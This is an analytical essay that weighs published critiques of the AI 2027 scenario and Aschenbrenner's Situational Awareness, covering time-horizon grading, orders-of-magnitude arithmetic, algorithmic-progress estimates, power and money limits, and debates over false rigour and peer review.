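In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared METR's 80% time horizons with both curves as part of a wider grading of the scenario. Progress was running at 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the original chart, so AI would need about 18 months to cover what the curve covers in 12. The same progress was very slightly ahead of a central run of the April 2025 model, at 1.04 times the predicted pace.

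The team chose a central run by taking the runs that reach a superhuman coder in March 2027, calculating their median time horizon for each month and picking the run that stayed closest to that median. The drawn curve and the central run are therefore similar in early 2027, but in 2025 only the drawn curve is already climbing steeply.

As a simplified example, suppose two forecasts both have the time horizon rising from 15 minutes in March 2025 to ten working years in March 2027. The first expects four doublings by December 2025, to four hours. The second expects two, to one hour, and much faster growth later. If the best AI in December has a time horizon of one hour, it is far behind the first forecast and exactly on schedule for the second, although both give the same date for the superhuman coder.

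Both published figures are correct. The 1.04 is better for judging the model, but a person who trusted the chart should use 0.66, and Lifland had already said that it was reasonable to judge the team by the chart. The two authors estimate that their replacement model would have given a result between these figures if they had used it in April 2025.

The 1.04 figure is also weak evidence for a superhuman coder in March 2027, because the central run puts most of its growth late and so looks much like a slower forecast for the first year. How quickly the doubling times shorten would distinguish the two, but METR (2026) noted that there was still little data on this. The replacement model, like the original, is highly sensitive to it.

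Readers who did their own fits faced similar choices. In *sorenj's Shortform*, a post on the same forum, one reader found AI "pretty close to on track" with AI 2027 by METR's measure, even though the second half of 2025 had felt slower. That fit began with Claude 3 Opus, a model from 2024, so it left out the slower years before it. METR also later corrected a mistake in its calculations, which cut the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from 14.5 hours to 12 but slightly raised the 80% time horizons, which the grading used.

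### Whether the mathematics drove the decisions

When Lifland explained on the forum how he had made the chart, a reader asked why he hadn't sampled runs from the real model until one matched the story. The reader was also uneasy that AI 2027 seemed to be presented as just a story while offering calculations in support of it, though those calculations had not directly produced the story or the plots. The reader feared that "the math lends credibility without being that relevant to the real decisions".

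Kokotajlo agreed that the team should have been clearer. He confirmed that the 2027 date came from his own median at the time of writing. The team's medians at publication were later, which he found awkward but not a big deal. He recalled telling Roose about them, though they don't appear in Roose's article. His reasons for taking the team's dates seriously were their track records and the unusual amount of thought they had put in. But he said they weren't asking people to trust them. They had put their reasoning online for everyone to criticise, and they planned to keep improving it.

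Kokotajlo granted most of what the reader feared when he traced the date to his own median. His remaining defence is that the team published its work so that others could check it. That defence holds for the simulation, in which outsiders found real errors within weeks, but not for the chart. The code that drew the curve was not in the public repository, so titotal could see that the doublings looked wrong but could not find the faulty formula. The team itself didn't find it until late 2025.

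## What critics found in the orders of magnitude of Situational Awareness

titotal could test AI 2027's formulas by running its code. Situational Awareness has no code. Aschenbrenner's forecast rests on a few yearly rates, a sum and a chart, so people who doubted it argued about what the rates measure, whether anyone can add them together and what the chart's labels mean. Anyone can check the sum on paper, and the yearly rates give a total ten times smaller than the 100,000-fold gain he forecast.

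### The sum

Aschenbrenner counts the orders of magnitude (OOMs) between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, then forecasts how many will follow by the end of 2027. Adding OOMs means multiplying the gains they represent, so 2 OOMs plus 3 OOMs is a hundredfold gain times a thousandfold gain.

| | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 3.5 to 4 OOMs | 2 OOMs "very likely", 3 "plausible" | outside estimates of each training run |
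| Algorithms | 1 to 2 OOMs | 1 to 3 OOMs, best guess 2 | inferred from how well models perform |
| Total | 4.5 to 6 OOMs | 3 to 6 OOMs, best guess 5 | the two rows above |
| Unhobbling | raw model to chatbot | chatbot to agent | no agreed unit |
| Human comparison | preschooler to smart high-schooler | expert who can do AI research | no agreed unit |

Compute is the best known of these quantities, though even the figure for GPT-4 varies fivefold, from 8 × 10^24 to 4 × 10^25 operations.

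Aschenbrenner estimates that compute and algorithms each add half an order of magnitude (OOM) a year. Over four years that makes 4 OOMs, or a 10,000-fold increase, but his best guess is 5. The extra OOM has to come from compute, and he considered only 2 OOMs of compute very likely. A third would require a computing cluster costing $100 billion or more. Without it, the total would fall short of the previous jump, which was at least 4.5 OOMs, and he argues that the next jump will be as big. He illustrates the 5 OOMs by saying that if GPT-4 took three months to train, a laboratory in 2027 could train a similar model in a minute. With 4 OOMs, it would take about 13 minutes.

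The gap is fairly easy to close. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, nearly five years before the end of 2027, so one OOM a year would bring the total close to 5. Compute has also grown faster than Aschenbrenner's long-run trend. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or 0.7 OOMs a year. Adding half an OOM a year from algorithms gives 4.8 OOMs in four years. His total was therefore reasonable, even though the rates he gave don't produce it.

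### What an OOM of better algorithms means

Researchers can count the operations in a training run without testing the model, but they can only measure a better algorithm by its results.

This makes one of the essay's main claims partly true by definition. Aschenbrenner writes that with each OOM of effective compute, models "predictably, reliably get better". But if a model does better than its computing budget would suggest, researchers count the surplus as algorithmic progress, which raises its effective compute. If a model disappoints, they can say that its algorithms were worse. For example, xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, and Epoch AI lists it as the largest known training run. Yet *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, reports that testers did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals, and that some people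 suspect it lacked other laboratories' algorithmic improvements. They may be right, but effective compute can only predict results if researchers estimate the algorithmic part before seeing them.

Aschenbrenner did fix the rate of algorithmic progress in advance, by projecting a past rate forward. His best data came from image recognition, where the computing needed for a given result fell by about half an order of magnitude (OOM) a year from 2012 to 2021. Epoch AI had found a similar rate for language models, with wider error bars. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three other figures of around three- to fourfold a year, which is close to half an OOM. One of them is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

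Other estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates a four- to fivefold gain a year, but one of its 95% intervals runs from no gain to tenfold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a non-profit that warns about the dangers of AI, estimates 16- to 60-fold a year for 2023 to 2025, including improvements made after the main training. The error bars in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold. Its author's best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. He blames the uncertainty on a shortage of data, since companies often don't reveal how much computing they used and few benchmarks stay useful for long.

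The date depends heavily on the assumed rate of efficiency gains. Suppose an automated AI researcher needs exactly 5 OOMs more effective compute than GPT-4, and physical compute grows by 0.7 OOMs a year. If algorithms and data make training twice as efficient every year, the total reaches 5 OOMs in March 2028. At tenfold it does so in early 2026, and at fiftyfold in spring 2025. Aschenbrenner's rate of half an OOM a year, or about threefold, is towards the low end of Epoch AI's range, though the comparison is loose because that range includes later stages of training that he partly counts as unhobbling. Critics who say he guessed the rate therefore have a good point, but they can't assume he guessed too high.

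### Whether the gains add up

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested whether algorithmic gains multiply. They trained small models, changed their components one at a time and measured how much computing each version needed to reach the same score. Multiplied together, the separate gains over an LSTM, the older kind of language model that transformers replaced, came to 21.7-fold, but combining the changes in one model produced a gain of only 7.9-fold. In Aschenbrenner's orders of magnitude (OOMs), the separate gains add up to 1.3 and the measured combined gain was 0.9.

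They also found that an algorithm's benefit can depend on how much computing goes into the model. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from about eightfold to 29-fold as the target performance rose. Extrapolating to the scale of 2023, they attributed 88% of the gains they could account for, measured in orders of magnitude, to two changes that help more at larger scale: the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

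If that is right, some of the apparently steady algorithmic progress comes from using more compute with the same algorithm. The measured pace also depends on which algorithm is the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of modern transformers that differ only in training compute. Their efficiency improves by about 63% a year compared with LSTMs, but doesn't improve at all compared with an ordinary transformer.

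The trend from 2012 to 2023 includes the gain from switching to transformers. GPT-2 was already a transformer, so its successors couldn't make that gain again, which is a problem for the essay's use of the trend. Aschenbrenner saw part of this problem. His estimate of the algorithmic gains between GPT-2 and GPT-4 went as low as one order of magnitude, partly because GPT-3 was mostly a larger GPT-2. But he used the full trend for the years after GPT-4.

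Gundlach and colleagues' largest experiments, however, used about 10^18 operations, so they had to extrapolate a long way to reach modern models, and they didn't test better data or post-training. Comparing two transformers removes the effect of the switch from LSTMs. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does far better on MMLU, a test of exam questions. Epoch AI estimates from this that algorithmic efficiency improved two- to fivefold a year, or 0.3 to 0.7 OOMs, with Aschenbrenner's figure in the middle. The comparison covers only one pair of models and one test, but it suggests that his rate holds even if much of the longer trend behind it came from the switch to transformers, which won't be repeated.

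### Unhobbling has no unit

Aschenbrenner left unhobbling off his graph, although he thought its gains were at least roughly as large as those from compute. His examples come with multipliers, which makes them look easy to add. Human raters liked a small model trained on human feedback as much as a model over 100 times larger without that training. On mathematics problems, step-by-step reasoning helped as much as a more than tenfold increase in effective compute.

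A hundredfold gain in what raters like and a tenfold gain in mathematics can't be multiplied into a thousandfold gain in anything. Training that makes answers more pleasant to read may do little for the mathematics, and neither figure measures how much closer the model is to doing a researcher's job.

The most ambitious calculation concerns giving models longer to think. Aschenbrenner assumed that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute, a token being a word or part of one. At that rate, the models of 2024 could think usefully for the equivalent of a few minutes. Several months' worth of thinking would take millions of tokens, about 4 OOMs more. He converted this into training compute using experiments with the board game Hex, in which 1.2 OOMs more compute during play made up for about 1 OOM less in training. If language models followed a similar rule, 4 OOMs of extra thinking would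 be worth about 3 OOMs of training.

The argument depends mostly on that "if". Hex has fixed rules and a clear winner, while a researcher often has to decide what would count as a good result. The conversion therefore gives a possible size for the gain rather than a prediction.

Aschenbrenner was right to stress unhobbling, but his straight line left out one of the most important developments of the next two years: reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. OpenAI released its first in September 2024, three months after the essay. Since then, the top score on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that don't reason. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that reasoning improved models about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, though it also made them much more expensive to run.

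### The schoolchildren on the chart

Aschenbrenner's chart has two vertical axes, with effective compute on the left and a scale from preschooler to AI researcher on the right. The day after he published it, Gary Marcus (2024) argued in *AGI by 2027?* that the double axis "presupposes its own conclusion" and called every data point imaginary.

He overstated the case against the left side. The compute figures come from published estimates, and the caption describes the whole graph as a rough estimate. His criticism of the right side holds, because no measurement places a smart high-schooler at a particular number of OOMs. The labels for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 are Aschenbrenner's impressions, and even if all three are fair, they don't show where the next model belongs.

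It also isn't clear what another jump of the same size would mean for a person. Aschenbrenner remarks that AI is developing at roughly three times the pace of a child, which fits going from a four-year-old to a seventeen-year-old in four years. Another thirteen years would make a thirty-year-old, who could well be a researcher. But people change much less between 17 and 30 than between 4 and 17, and few thirty-year-olds can do AI research, so the comparison leads to an expert only if one assumes that the thirty-year-old is one.

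Marcus also denied that GPT-4 was the equal of a smart high-schooler. He wrote that even if it had a robot body, he wouldn't hire it as a lifeguard or to work in a restaurant or a grocery store. Those examples aren't relevant to Aschenbrenner's forecast, which was about automating jobs that people can do remotely. Marcus also wrote that smart high-schoolers do original work, such as science fair projects, and that he didn't know of GPT-4 doing anything like that on its own. This is a better objection, because originality is part of a researcher's job.

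Aschenbrenner's evidence for calling GPT-4 a "smart high schooler" was mainly exams. GPT-4 beat the vast majority of high-school students on nearly every standard test, and he attributed most of its remaining weaknesses to hobbling. That explanation may often be correct, but it makes the label hard to refute, because any failure can be blamed on hobbling.

The ladder also measures different abilities at different steps. Situational Awareness ranks GPT-2 as a preschooler because it could do a few things that would impress us in a preschooler, such as telling a partly coherent story. But GPT-2 could not learn the way a preschooler does, which is how a child eventually becomes a researcher. The AI researcher at the top of the ladder has to learn a company's ways, correct its own mistakes and build on earlier experiments. Nothing in the lower steps shows that this ability to learn grows with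 effective compute.

A defender can drop the comparison with children and still keep the forecast, because a machine doesn't have to resemble a high-schooler to do AI research later. Aschenbrenner had better evidence in the history of benchmarks. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the best models scored about 5% in 2021 and 50% a year later, far above what professional forecasters had expected, and by 2024 they had passed 90%. This is a strong reason not to assume that AI will stall on the tasks it currently does badly, but it doesn't show how many OOMs a researcher's job requires.

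### Power, data and money

Other critics accepted much of the argument about AI's abilities but doubted that the physical world could keep up. In *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI* (Nautilus, 2024), the reviewer agreed that AI would soon outsmart people but not that an explosion of progress would follow. The reviewer pointed out that Aschenbrenner expected the most advanced models to need 10 gigawatts of power by 2028 and 100 by 2030, while a typical power plant supplies about one. The robots, factories and mines needed for such progress would depend on each other and on people to approve plans and move materials. CERN, the particle physics laboratory, spent $20 million and several years just planning its next collider.

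This objection is stronger against the essay's later chapters than against its count up to 2027. The largest AI data centres are approaching one gigawatt, and companies can build sites of that size in about two years, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Power has therefore not stopped training runs from growing at the rate the count requires. But reaching 10 gigawatts by 2028 would require a tenfold increase in about two years, and the reviewer's doubts about that look well founded.

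Aschenbrenner himself raised the problem of limited training data, in more detail than most of his critics. Meta had trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens, and a standard collection of web pages contained about 30 trillion after simple removal of duplicates. Training on the same text repeatedly helps for a while, but the benefit almost disappears after 16 rounds.

Aschenbrenner expected laboratories to get round the shortage of training data by having models practise on problems and discuss material with themselves, much as a student works through a hard textbook. At the time he had little to support this beyond that analogy and the confidence of industry insiders. Later evidence favours his view. Epoch AI argues in its article on software progress that better data, including text written by other models, may account for most of the recent gains in efficiency. The Nautilus reviewer's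 deeper worry still stands, which is that models can't learn unrecorded knowledge that exists only in people's heads or in the behaviour of physical objects.

Money may be the firmest limit on the growth of compute. Training costs rise about 3.5-fold a year, while a dollar spent on AI chips buys 49% more performance each year. Together these give roughly the fivefold annual growth in compute, so more than three-quarters of that growth, measured in orders of magnitude, comes from higher spending. Investment in AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows only 2.5-fold a year, and the leading laboratories can outpace that only while their share of the world's supply is rising. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* suggests they could capture a much larger share within a few years, after which their growth would depend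 more directly on total production.

A slowdown in compute would probably slow algorithmic progress too. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* explains that some algorithmic advances do little or nothing for small models, so researchers need large amounts of compute to discover them and benefit from them. The gains from compute and algorithms, which Aschenbrenner adds together, might therefore shrink at the same time.

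In an addendum, Aschenbrenner acknowledged that spending could not go far beyond a trillion-dollar cluster and that growth would become a "slow slog" after the early 2030s. He wrote that if AGI hadn't arrived in the next five to ten years, it might be a long way off. He used this to argue that the most likely year for AGI falls in this decade, which is reasonable. But the argument also implies a long tail of later dates, so the median could be much later than 2027 even if every rate in the essay were correct.

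### Arguing without code

When the AI 2027 team fixed the bug in its research speed-up, it could report that the median had moved by nine months. But none of the objections to Situational Awareness produces a new date, because Aschenbrenner never gave a formula for converting orders of magnitude into the ability to do research. Marcus could call the chart make-believe, and Aschenbrenner's admirers could point to his warning about large error bars, but neither side could show how much the other's point should change the forecast.

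A reader can find the missing order of magnitude in Situational Awareness in a few minutes by working through the essay's numbers by hand, but nobody identified the bug in AI 2027 for eight months, even though the code was public.

Both forecasts depend on a guess about how much progress AI needs to reach a given level of ability. In AI 2027, the guess is the time horizon an AI must reach to count as a superhuman coder. Lifland gave a range for it, so critics could see how uncertain he was and test how changing the range affected the forecast. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner made the same kind of guess by writing "AI researcher" beside a line on a chart, without giving a range.

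AI 2027 had simulation code but still faced deeper objections about what its inputs mean. Gundlach and colleagues name it among the forecasts that assume training efficiency improves smoothly regardless of how much computing a company uses. Finding that problem took new experiments, because running the simulation would never have revealed it.

Parts of Situational Awareness can be tested against events, even without code. *How did Leopold do?* (2026), by an admirer who had Claude grade the essay that March, found that its clearest miss was AI revenue. Aschenbrenner had given a figure and a date for revenue, which he never did for the number of orders of magnitude between a high-schooler and a researcher.

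## Praise for the supplements and the charge of false rigour

The AI Futures Project published much more supporting material than Aschenbrenner had. Specialists disagreed about whether the material made AI 2027 a better forecast or only a more convincing one.

### What people praised

Scott Alexander wrote that the supplements turned AI 2027 from a "cool story" into a "research-backed debate contribution", then listed things he had changed his mind about while working on it. One was whether AI could go from human level to superintelligence in about a year, before anyone had time to build more chip factories. Sceptics think it couldn't, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and being cleverer doesn't give them more of it.

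In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander answers them by arguing that about half of the progress since 2020 came from better algorithms, and that researchers who think faster can get somewhat more out of a fixed supply of computing power. The team asked AI researchers how much faster they would work with many AI assistants and no extra computing power, and most said somewhat faster. Each small gain then speeds up the next, and in the team's model these gains add up to a takeoff that lasts roughly a year.

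"Somewhat faster" is weak evidence for that conclusion, and a survey of guesses can't show that the gains compound. But a sceptic can dispute the half, the survey or the compounding, which he couldn't do if he were given only a story in which AI becomes far more capable over the summer without explanation. This is the best argument for the supplements, and it holds even if their numbers are wrong.

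Yoshua Bengio claimed less in his recommendation on the front page. He wrote that "nobody has a crystal ball", but valued this kind of scenario for helping people notice important questions and for illustrating what emerging risks could lead to. He did not vouch for the date or mention the models. *Review: AI 2027*, in Inference Magazine, recommends the work both as a step-by-step forecast and as speculative fiction that grew out of the AI laboratories' way of thinking. The reviewer cited the team's credentials, starting with Kokotajlo's 2021 predictions, to show that it could forecast AI progress.

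The warmest praise for the research itself came from a LessWrong reader who had spent more than a decade writing forecasts of emerging technologies. The reader put AI 2027 and its supplements in the top 1% of such reports, including some that executives buy for $5,000 a copy. In the reader's experience, people who simply believe the conclusions of such reports tend to fare badly. The reports are useful because a toy model lets people see which assumptions lead to which conclusions, provided that the forecasters mark their assumptions clearly.

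Some people who rejected the dates still found the detail useful. Alexander had said that the team wanted the scenario to be concrete enough for others to call it totally wrong and write their own. Lunt quotes this in *My AI Predictions for 2027*. He thought the forecast was "way off" and had imagined gloating at Christmas 2027, but realised that this wouldn't count unless he published his own predictions first. The scenario provoked him into making a forecast that events can test, which most critics of AI timelines have not done.

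Such praise from people who know AI well is decent evidence that the story was worth reading, but very little evidence about the simulation's numbers. The team had sent its timelines supplement to everyone who received the later drafts of the story, but it believed that almost none of them had looked at it. The FutureSearch forecasters did look at it, though the team mainly wanted their estimates of the inputs. The team estimated that it had put about 5% as much effort into the timelines model as into the scenario.

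The same goes for some of the criticism. In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, Marcus writes that no expense was spared, and lists a website, a domain name, "fancy graphs" and "big name authors". The prose reminded him of a thriller. He says he read "a little piece of it in draft", but according to a comment under titotal's critique, the team had sent him all of it, including the background research.

### What the charge of false rigour requires

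titotal suspected that a compelling story combined with seemingly rigorous research was the "secret sauce" that made AI 2027 go viral. He had no objection to crude models, which he thought could be a useful exercise, or to science fiction. He objected to people presenting a "shoddy toy model" as rigorous research, attaching it to a short story and promoting the result on podcasts. What bothered him most was that he had seen people base life decisions on it. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum summed up his position as saying that the research should not persuade anyone who wasn't already convinced.

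*The methodological limits of the AI 2027 forecast* makes a similar complaint about an "illusion of rigor" and credits Marcus with the point that AI 2027 lacks the probabilistic framework a serious forecast needs. That criticism applies to the story, which follows one sequence of events without assigning a probability to the whole, but not to the supplements, which give probability distributions for both the superhuman coder and superintelligence. The problem with the supplements was how heavily those distributions depended on inputs the forecasters had chosen by judgment.

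The charge of false rigour holds only if the numbers made people more confident, were too weak to justify that confidence, and had weaknesses that readers couldn't see. The numbers would not have misled readers who didn't rely on them or who could easily see how weak they were.

### Whether the numbers made people more confident

They seem to have had this effect on Alexander himself. In AI 2027, superintelligence converts industry to its own purposes in about a year. Alexander estimated that the wartime conversion of American factories, which Kokotajlo also cited, had taken about three years. He wrote that he was sceptical of the one-year figure, but that the forecasters had "done their homework" and he could object only "based on vague heuristics". He didn't adopt their estimate, but he gave his own doubts less weight because they had done calculations.

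The research also affected how the press classified AI 2027. In his New York Times article, which The Star reprinted, Roose described *Situational Awareness* and an essay by Anthropic's chief executive as AI predictions in the form of a manifesto, but called AI 2027 a forecast scenario. Readers expect a manifesto to be one-sided and are less likely to expect that of a forecast.

Lifland acknowledged that Alexander and others had sometimes pointed to the length of the supplements as a reason to take the scenario seriously. He thought this was mostly fair but open to misunderstanding. Length is a poor guide, though, because writing more about an input that nobody can measure does not make its value any more certain. A long supplement does show that the forecasters worked hard, and it may show that they considered many objections.

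Other readers ignored the calculations. One critic on LessWrong had never trusted the technical analysis much and had changed his views only because forecasters with a good record had these intuitions. He regarded their intuitions as real evidence, but of a different kind from an extrapolation of existing trends, and he thought the marketing had blurred the distinction. So the numbers raised the confidence of some attentive readers, but judging how far this was true of the wider readership requires data on who opened the supplements.

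### Whether they were too weak

The same critic argued that a forecaster who picks the curve and then the inputs that feel right "might as well draw the graph by hand" if the result is very sensitive to small changes. Lifland agreed that so many free choices were a reason to distrust the forecast, but replied that METR's measurements gave it some empirical basis and that nobody could forecast AGI by extrapolation alone.

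Writing the model down let titotal find a bug and let the team work out how much it mattered, neither of which would have been possible with a hand-drawn graph. Kokotajlo also said that the team would have rewritten the scenario if they had concluded from the model that 2027 was implausible. But this was a lenient test. Even FutureSearch, which gave the latest dates, had 2027 within its 80% range, so the model was never likely to rule the year out.

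A broader assessment came from RAND, an American research organisation that advises governments. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, rated how robust various signs of AI progress are:

| Signal | Robustness | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in computing power | High | necessary for better AI but not sufficient |
| Investment by AI companies | High | markets can be irrational |
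| Forecasts as a group moving earlier | High | definitions and participants vary |
| Models improving steadily with scale | Medium | assumes that current methods continue |
| Specific dates for AGI | Low | no track record, and very sensitive to inputs |

Sarma and colleagues were rating forecasts in general, and they rated how consistent and independent each signal is, not how well it predicts a date. They treat AI 2027 as the most detailed public account of the view that scaling up existing methods will lead to AGI within a few years. They contrast it with the view of economic sceptics, represented by *AI as Normal Technology*, in which Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will take decades to transform the economy, as electricity did. Kokotajlo and Narayanan both gave feedback on Sarma and colleagues' report. The report synthesises published work and includes no new test of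 any model. Language models wrote most of its text under the researchers' direction.

Sarma and colleagues also point out that the two camps are partly predicting different things. Someone who expects AGI by 2030 and someone who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 can both be right if companies are slow to adopt the technology. The AI 2027 timelines model covers only when AI reaches a given level of capability, so correcting it could not settle the disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor.

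If this premise holds, the critics are right about the date, but their case is weaker against the claim that there was a serious possibility of superhuman coders by 2027.

Davies makes a separate complaint in *ai 2027 misrepresents scientific reports*, which is that the scenario repeatedly cites reports containing no evidence for its predictions. A commenter replied that linking to papers that don't really support a point is poor practice, but that titotal's objections were much more worrying. That ranking seems right, because a report about today's AI can hardly prove what will happen in 2027, though a link placed after a prediction does look like a source for it.

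### Whether readers could see the weakness

The AI 2027 team was open about its uncertainty. On launch day, Alexander asked in Astral Codex Ten whether the team really thought things would move this fast, and answered "Sort of no." In the first footnote on the front page, the team also said that its median estimates were later than the dates in the story.

In MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a friendly reviewer regretted that AI 2027 had left its own warning "tucked away" in places like that footnote, and predicted a backlash, largely from people who aren't used to reading predictions. The reviewer guessed that most of AI 2027's authors gave superintelligence significantly less than a 90% chance of arriving before 2045, so they took a twenty-year wait more seriously than most people who had heard only the title would have guessed.

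These caveats also concerned the date, not the method. A reader who found the footnote would have learned that the team's medians were later, but not how much of the forecast came from judgment or that the team had picked the year before building the model. One commenter said most people he had talked to outside AI research were "extremely surprised" to hear that the supplements had not generated the story. The LessWrong user habryka, who had helped make AI 2027, saw the timelines supplement as a rough check that the premise wasn't crazy, and wondered whether it would have been better to have no supplements.

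In June 2025 Lifland told the LessWrong critic that he was hesitant to add a disclaimer about the less obvious choices of inputs, because people outside the forecasting community might conclude that the model was useless, while he thought it was "pretty informative". The team did add a line about intuitive judgment that December.

His worry was reasonable, since some people treat any admission of guesswork as proof that a calculation is worthless. But it also means he expected a plain description of the method to lower readers' confidence, and readers went without one for eight months. The critic warned him that omitting the description could backfire, because a prominent takedown would make the forecast less persuasive than a clear statement would have.

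The team also replies that it published its code, and that nobody could have found the errors otherwise. This is true, and titotal praised the authors for being open to criticism. Publishing the code is strong evidence against dishonesty, but it helps ordinary readers less, since they were never going to open the code and would learn of the weaknesses only if they came across titotal's critique. The charge of false rigour therefore holds for readers who took the supplements as the source of the date, but not for those who took them as the authors explaining their hunches. The authors should have made it easier to tell which reading was correct.

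### The tone of the critique, and who should do the reviewing

Mowshowitz called the substance of titotal's critique excellent but complained at some length about its tone. He objected to the word "bad" in the title and to the jabs throughout the text. He thought such a title served to lower AI 2027's prestige among people who would read nothing else.

The AI safety researcher Neel Nanda defended the title of titotal's critique. He said that many people read only titles, and that titotal's point was that a prestigious model didn't deserve its prestige. Another commenter thought the complaint about the title was one-sided, because AI 2027 had used gripping storytelling and a big media campaign to raise the status of short timelines, and nobody had scolded its authors for that. habryka replied that before the media campaign, AI 2027 had gone through the most intense round of feedback he had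 seen for any big writing project.

"Bad" in the title was a fair summary of titotal's view of the model, and his tone has no bearing on whether the code contained a bug. But Mowshowitz was right that critical headlines can mislead too. Someone who saw only the title would not have learned that the corrected model still left 2027 possible.

The economist Tyler Cowen had been saying for years that "AI doom talk" needed traditional peer review and formal modelling, and he considered himself vindicated. Mowshowitz found this absurd and replied that titotal's post was itself a peer review.

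One of Mowshowitz's readers explained that a journal editor would have chosen anonymous reviewers independent of the authors, who would have had to satisfy them before publication. AI 2027 was released to the public first, and titotal looked at the code only because the forecast kept spreading. If popularity triggers the checking, errors in famous forecasts will be caught, but only after those forecasts have had most of their influence. However, a journal might have taken a year to review a forecast that covered only the next two and a half years.

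As a middle course, Sarma and colleagues propose that independent institutions challenge the core assumptions of influential models, run sensitivity analyses and compare predictions with outcomes, as climate scientists and macroeconomists do. They write that outsiders have not systematically tried to reproduce such models or look for coding errors in them. AI 2027 received more scrutiny than they describe, since two outsiders found serious problems within months, but one of them was a physicist working in his spare time.

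### Whose assumptions

Another criticism concerns the authors' background rather than their arithmetic. AI companies benefit when people believe that their products will soon transform the world, and a forecaster who comes from one of them may still hold its beliefs. In *se gyges response to ai 2027*, a commenter called S.K. objects that the authors say they hope their scenario won't come true, and that Kokotajlo left OpenAI because of his concerns about safety. SE Gyges answers that leaving shows he disagreed with the company about at least one serious thing, but doesn't show that he gave up the rest of its assumptions.

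That is a fair reply to S.K., but where an assumption came from does not show whether it is false. The suspicion matters less for figures that outsiders can check, such as chip factory output, than for the inputs that Lifland and Jurkovic had to judge for themselves, because people who work among AI researchers may share a sense of what is plausible. FutureSearch's later dates are consistent with this, although its forecasters also gave specific reasons for them.

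Sarma and colleagues see a similar problem across the industry. The companies that make the largest investments often also make the most aggressive predictions, so neither is independent confirmation of the other. Commercial interest is a much stronger objection to Aschenbrenner, who was raising money for an investment fund, than to a non-profit that wants AI development to slow down.

### Many plausible steps

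Each detail added to a story of the future makes the whole story less likely. If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the chance that all ten happen is only about 11%. Yet readers tend to find a detailed story more likely, because concrete details make it easier to picture.

The authors would accept the arithmetic. They presented AI 2027 as one of many possible futures and never claimed that all of it would happen. Many details could also change without affecting the main argument. Even if China never stole the model, for example, the company could still lose control of its AI.

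The supplements are useful because they give separate estimates for the two steps that matter most to the date. Readers can compare the team's medians with the story and see that the story runs a few months ahead at both steps, which they would otherwise have had to guess.

### Deciding with a flawed model

Mowshowitz disagreed with titotal mainly about what standard a model should meet. As a physicist, titotal wanted a model to have a strong conceptual justification or a good fit with existing data before anyone based decisions on it. Mowshowitz agreed that the AI 2027 model was not reliable enough for something like a moon landing. But people have to make decisions about AI anyway, and he thought an explicit estimate with its reasons was better than "I made it up". The arguments in AI 2027 moved his expectations modestly earlier, though his median remained substantially later than 2027.

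Lifland and Kokotajlo similarly called their forecast "(unfortunately) the world's state-of-the-art" and challenged others to do better. The LessWrong critic replied that a model can be the best of its kind and still be too poor to use. Mowshowitz agreed in principle but thought the AI 2027 model was good enough.

A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum asked which less shoddy model he was supposed to use, and argued that intuition is also a kind of model, with no special claim to be right. Another reader countered that a formal model can be worse than none, because people win arguments by citing its numbers. His example was *Growth in a Time of Debt*, an economics paper that politicians in Europe used to justify austerity in the 2010s. Its spreadsheet covered about 20 countries, but one average included only 15, and the paper became much less convincing after others tried to reproduce it.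 The danger he described is real, and it is greatest when people rely on a single model to settle the matter. A third reader concluded that people should consult many different models, including some in which progress stalls, and give AI 2027's very little weight.

titotal's own advice was to make plans that are robust to extreme uncertainty and to avoid actions that could "blow up in your face". A reader who works on AI governance doubted that such plans always exist. Someone who expects AGI in a few years should perhaps join the current administration at once, while someone who expects it in thirty should spend years building expertise, and a compromise may work badly in both cases. Doing nothing is also a bet. The reader looked up what people had actually done because of short timelines and found them changing careers, saving more, or putting off a doctorate, a house or children. These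 seemed to him reasonable hedges, none of them irreversibly damaging. That is too quick about children, since people who wait may find that they can no longer have them.

A flawed model is good enough for a decision when every credible version of it leads to the same choice. Suppose that preparing for superhuman coders by the end of 2027 wastes one unit of effort if they don't arrive and saves five if they do. Preparing is then worthwhile if the chance that they arrive is above one in six, or about 17%. The original time-horizon method gave about 55% and the corrected one about 30%, so the errors would not have changed the decision. But the decision does depend on the model's most disputed assumption, that each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the last. Someone who doubted this, and so arrived at 12%, should not prepare.

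Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts to decide which scenarios to plan for, not which dates to plan around. They think governments should prepare for AGI the way defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan, without first agreeing on how likely it is. For this purpose, they consider the difference between 2027 and 2030 "of limited operational consequence". Mowshowitz thought the dates mattered more. He thought titotal's objections changed only the "price", meaning how soon to expect all this, but that even 2028 and 2029 were very different.

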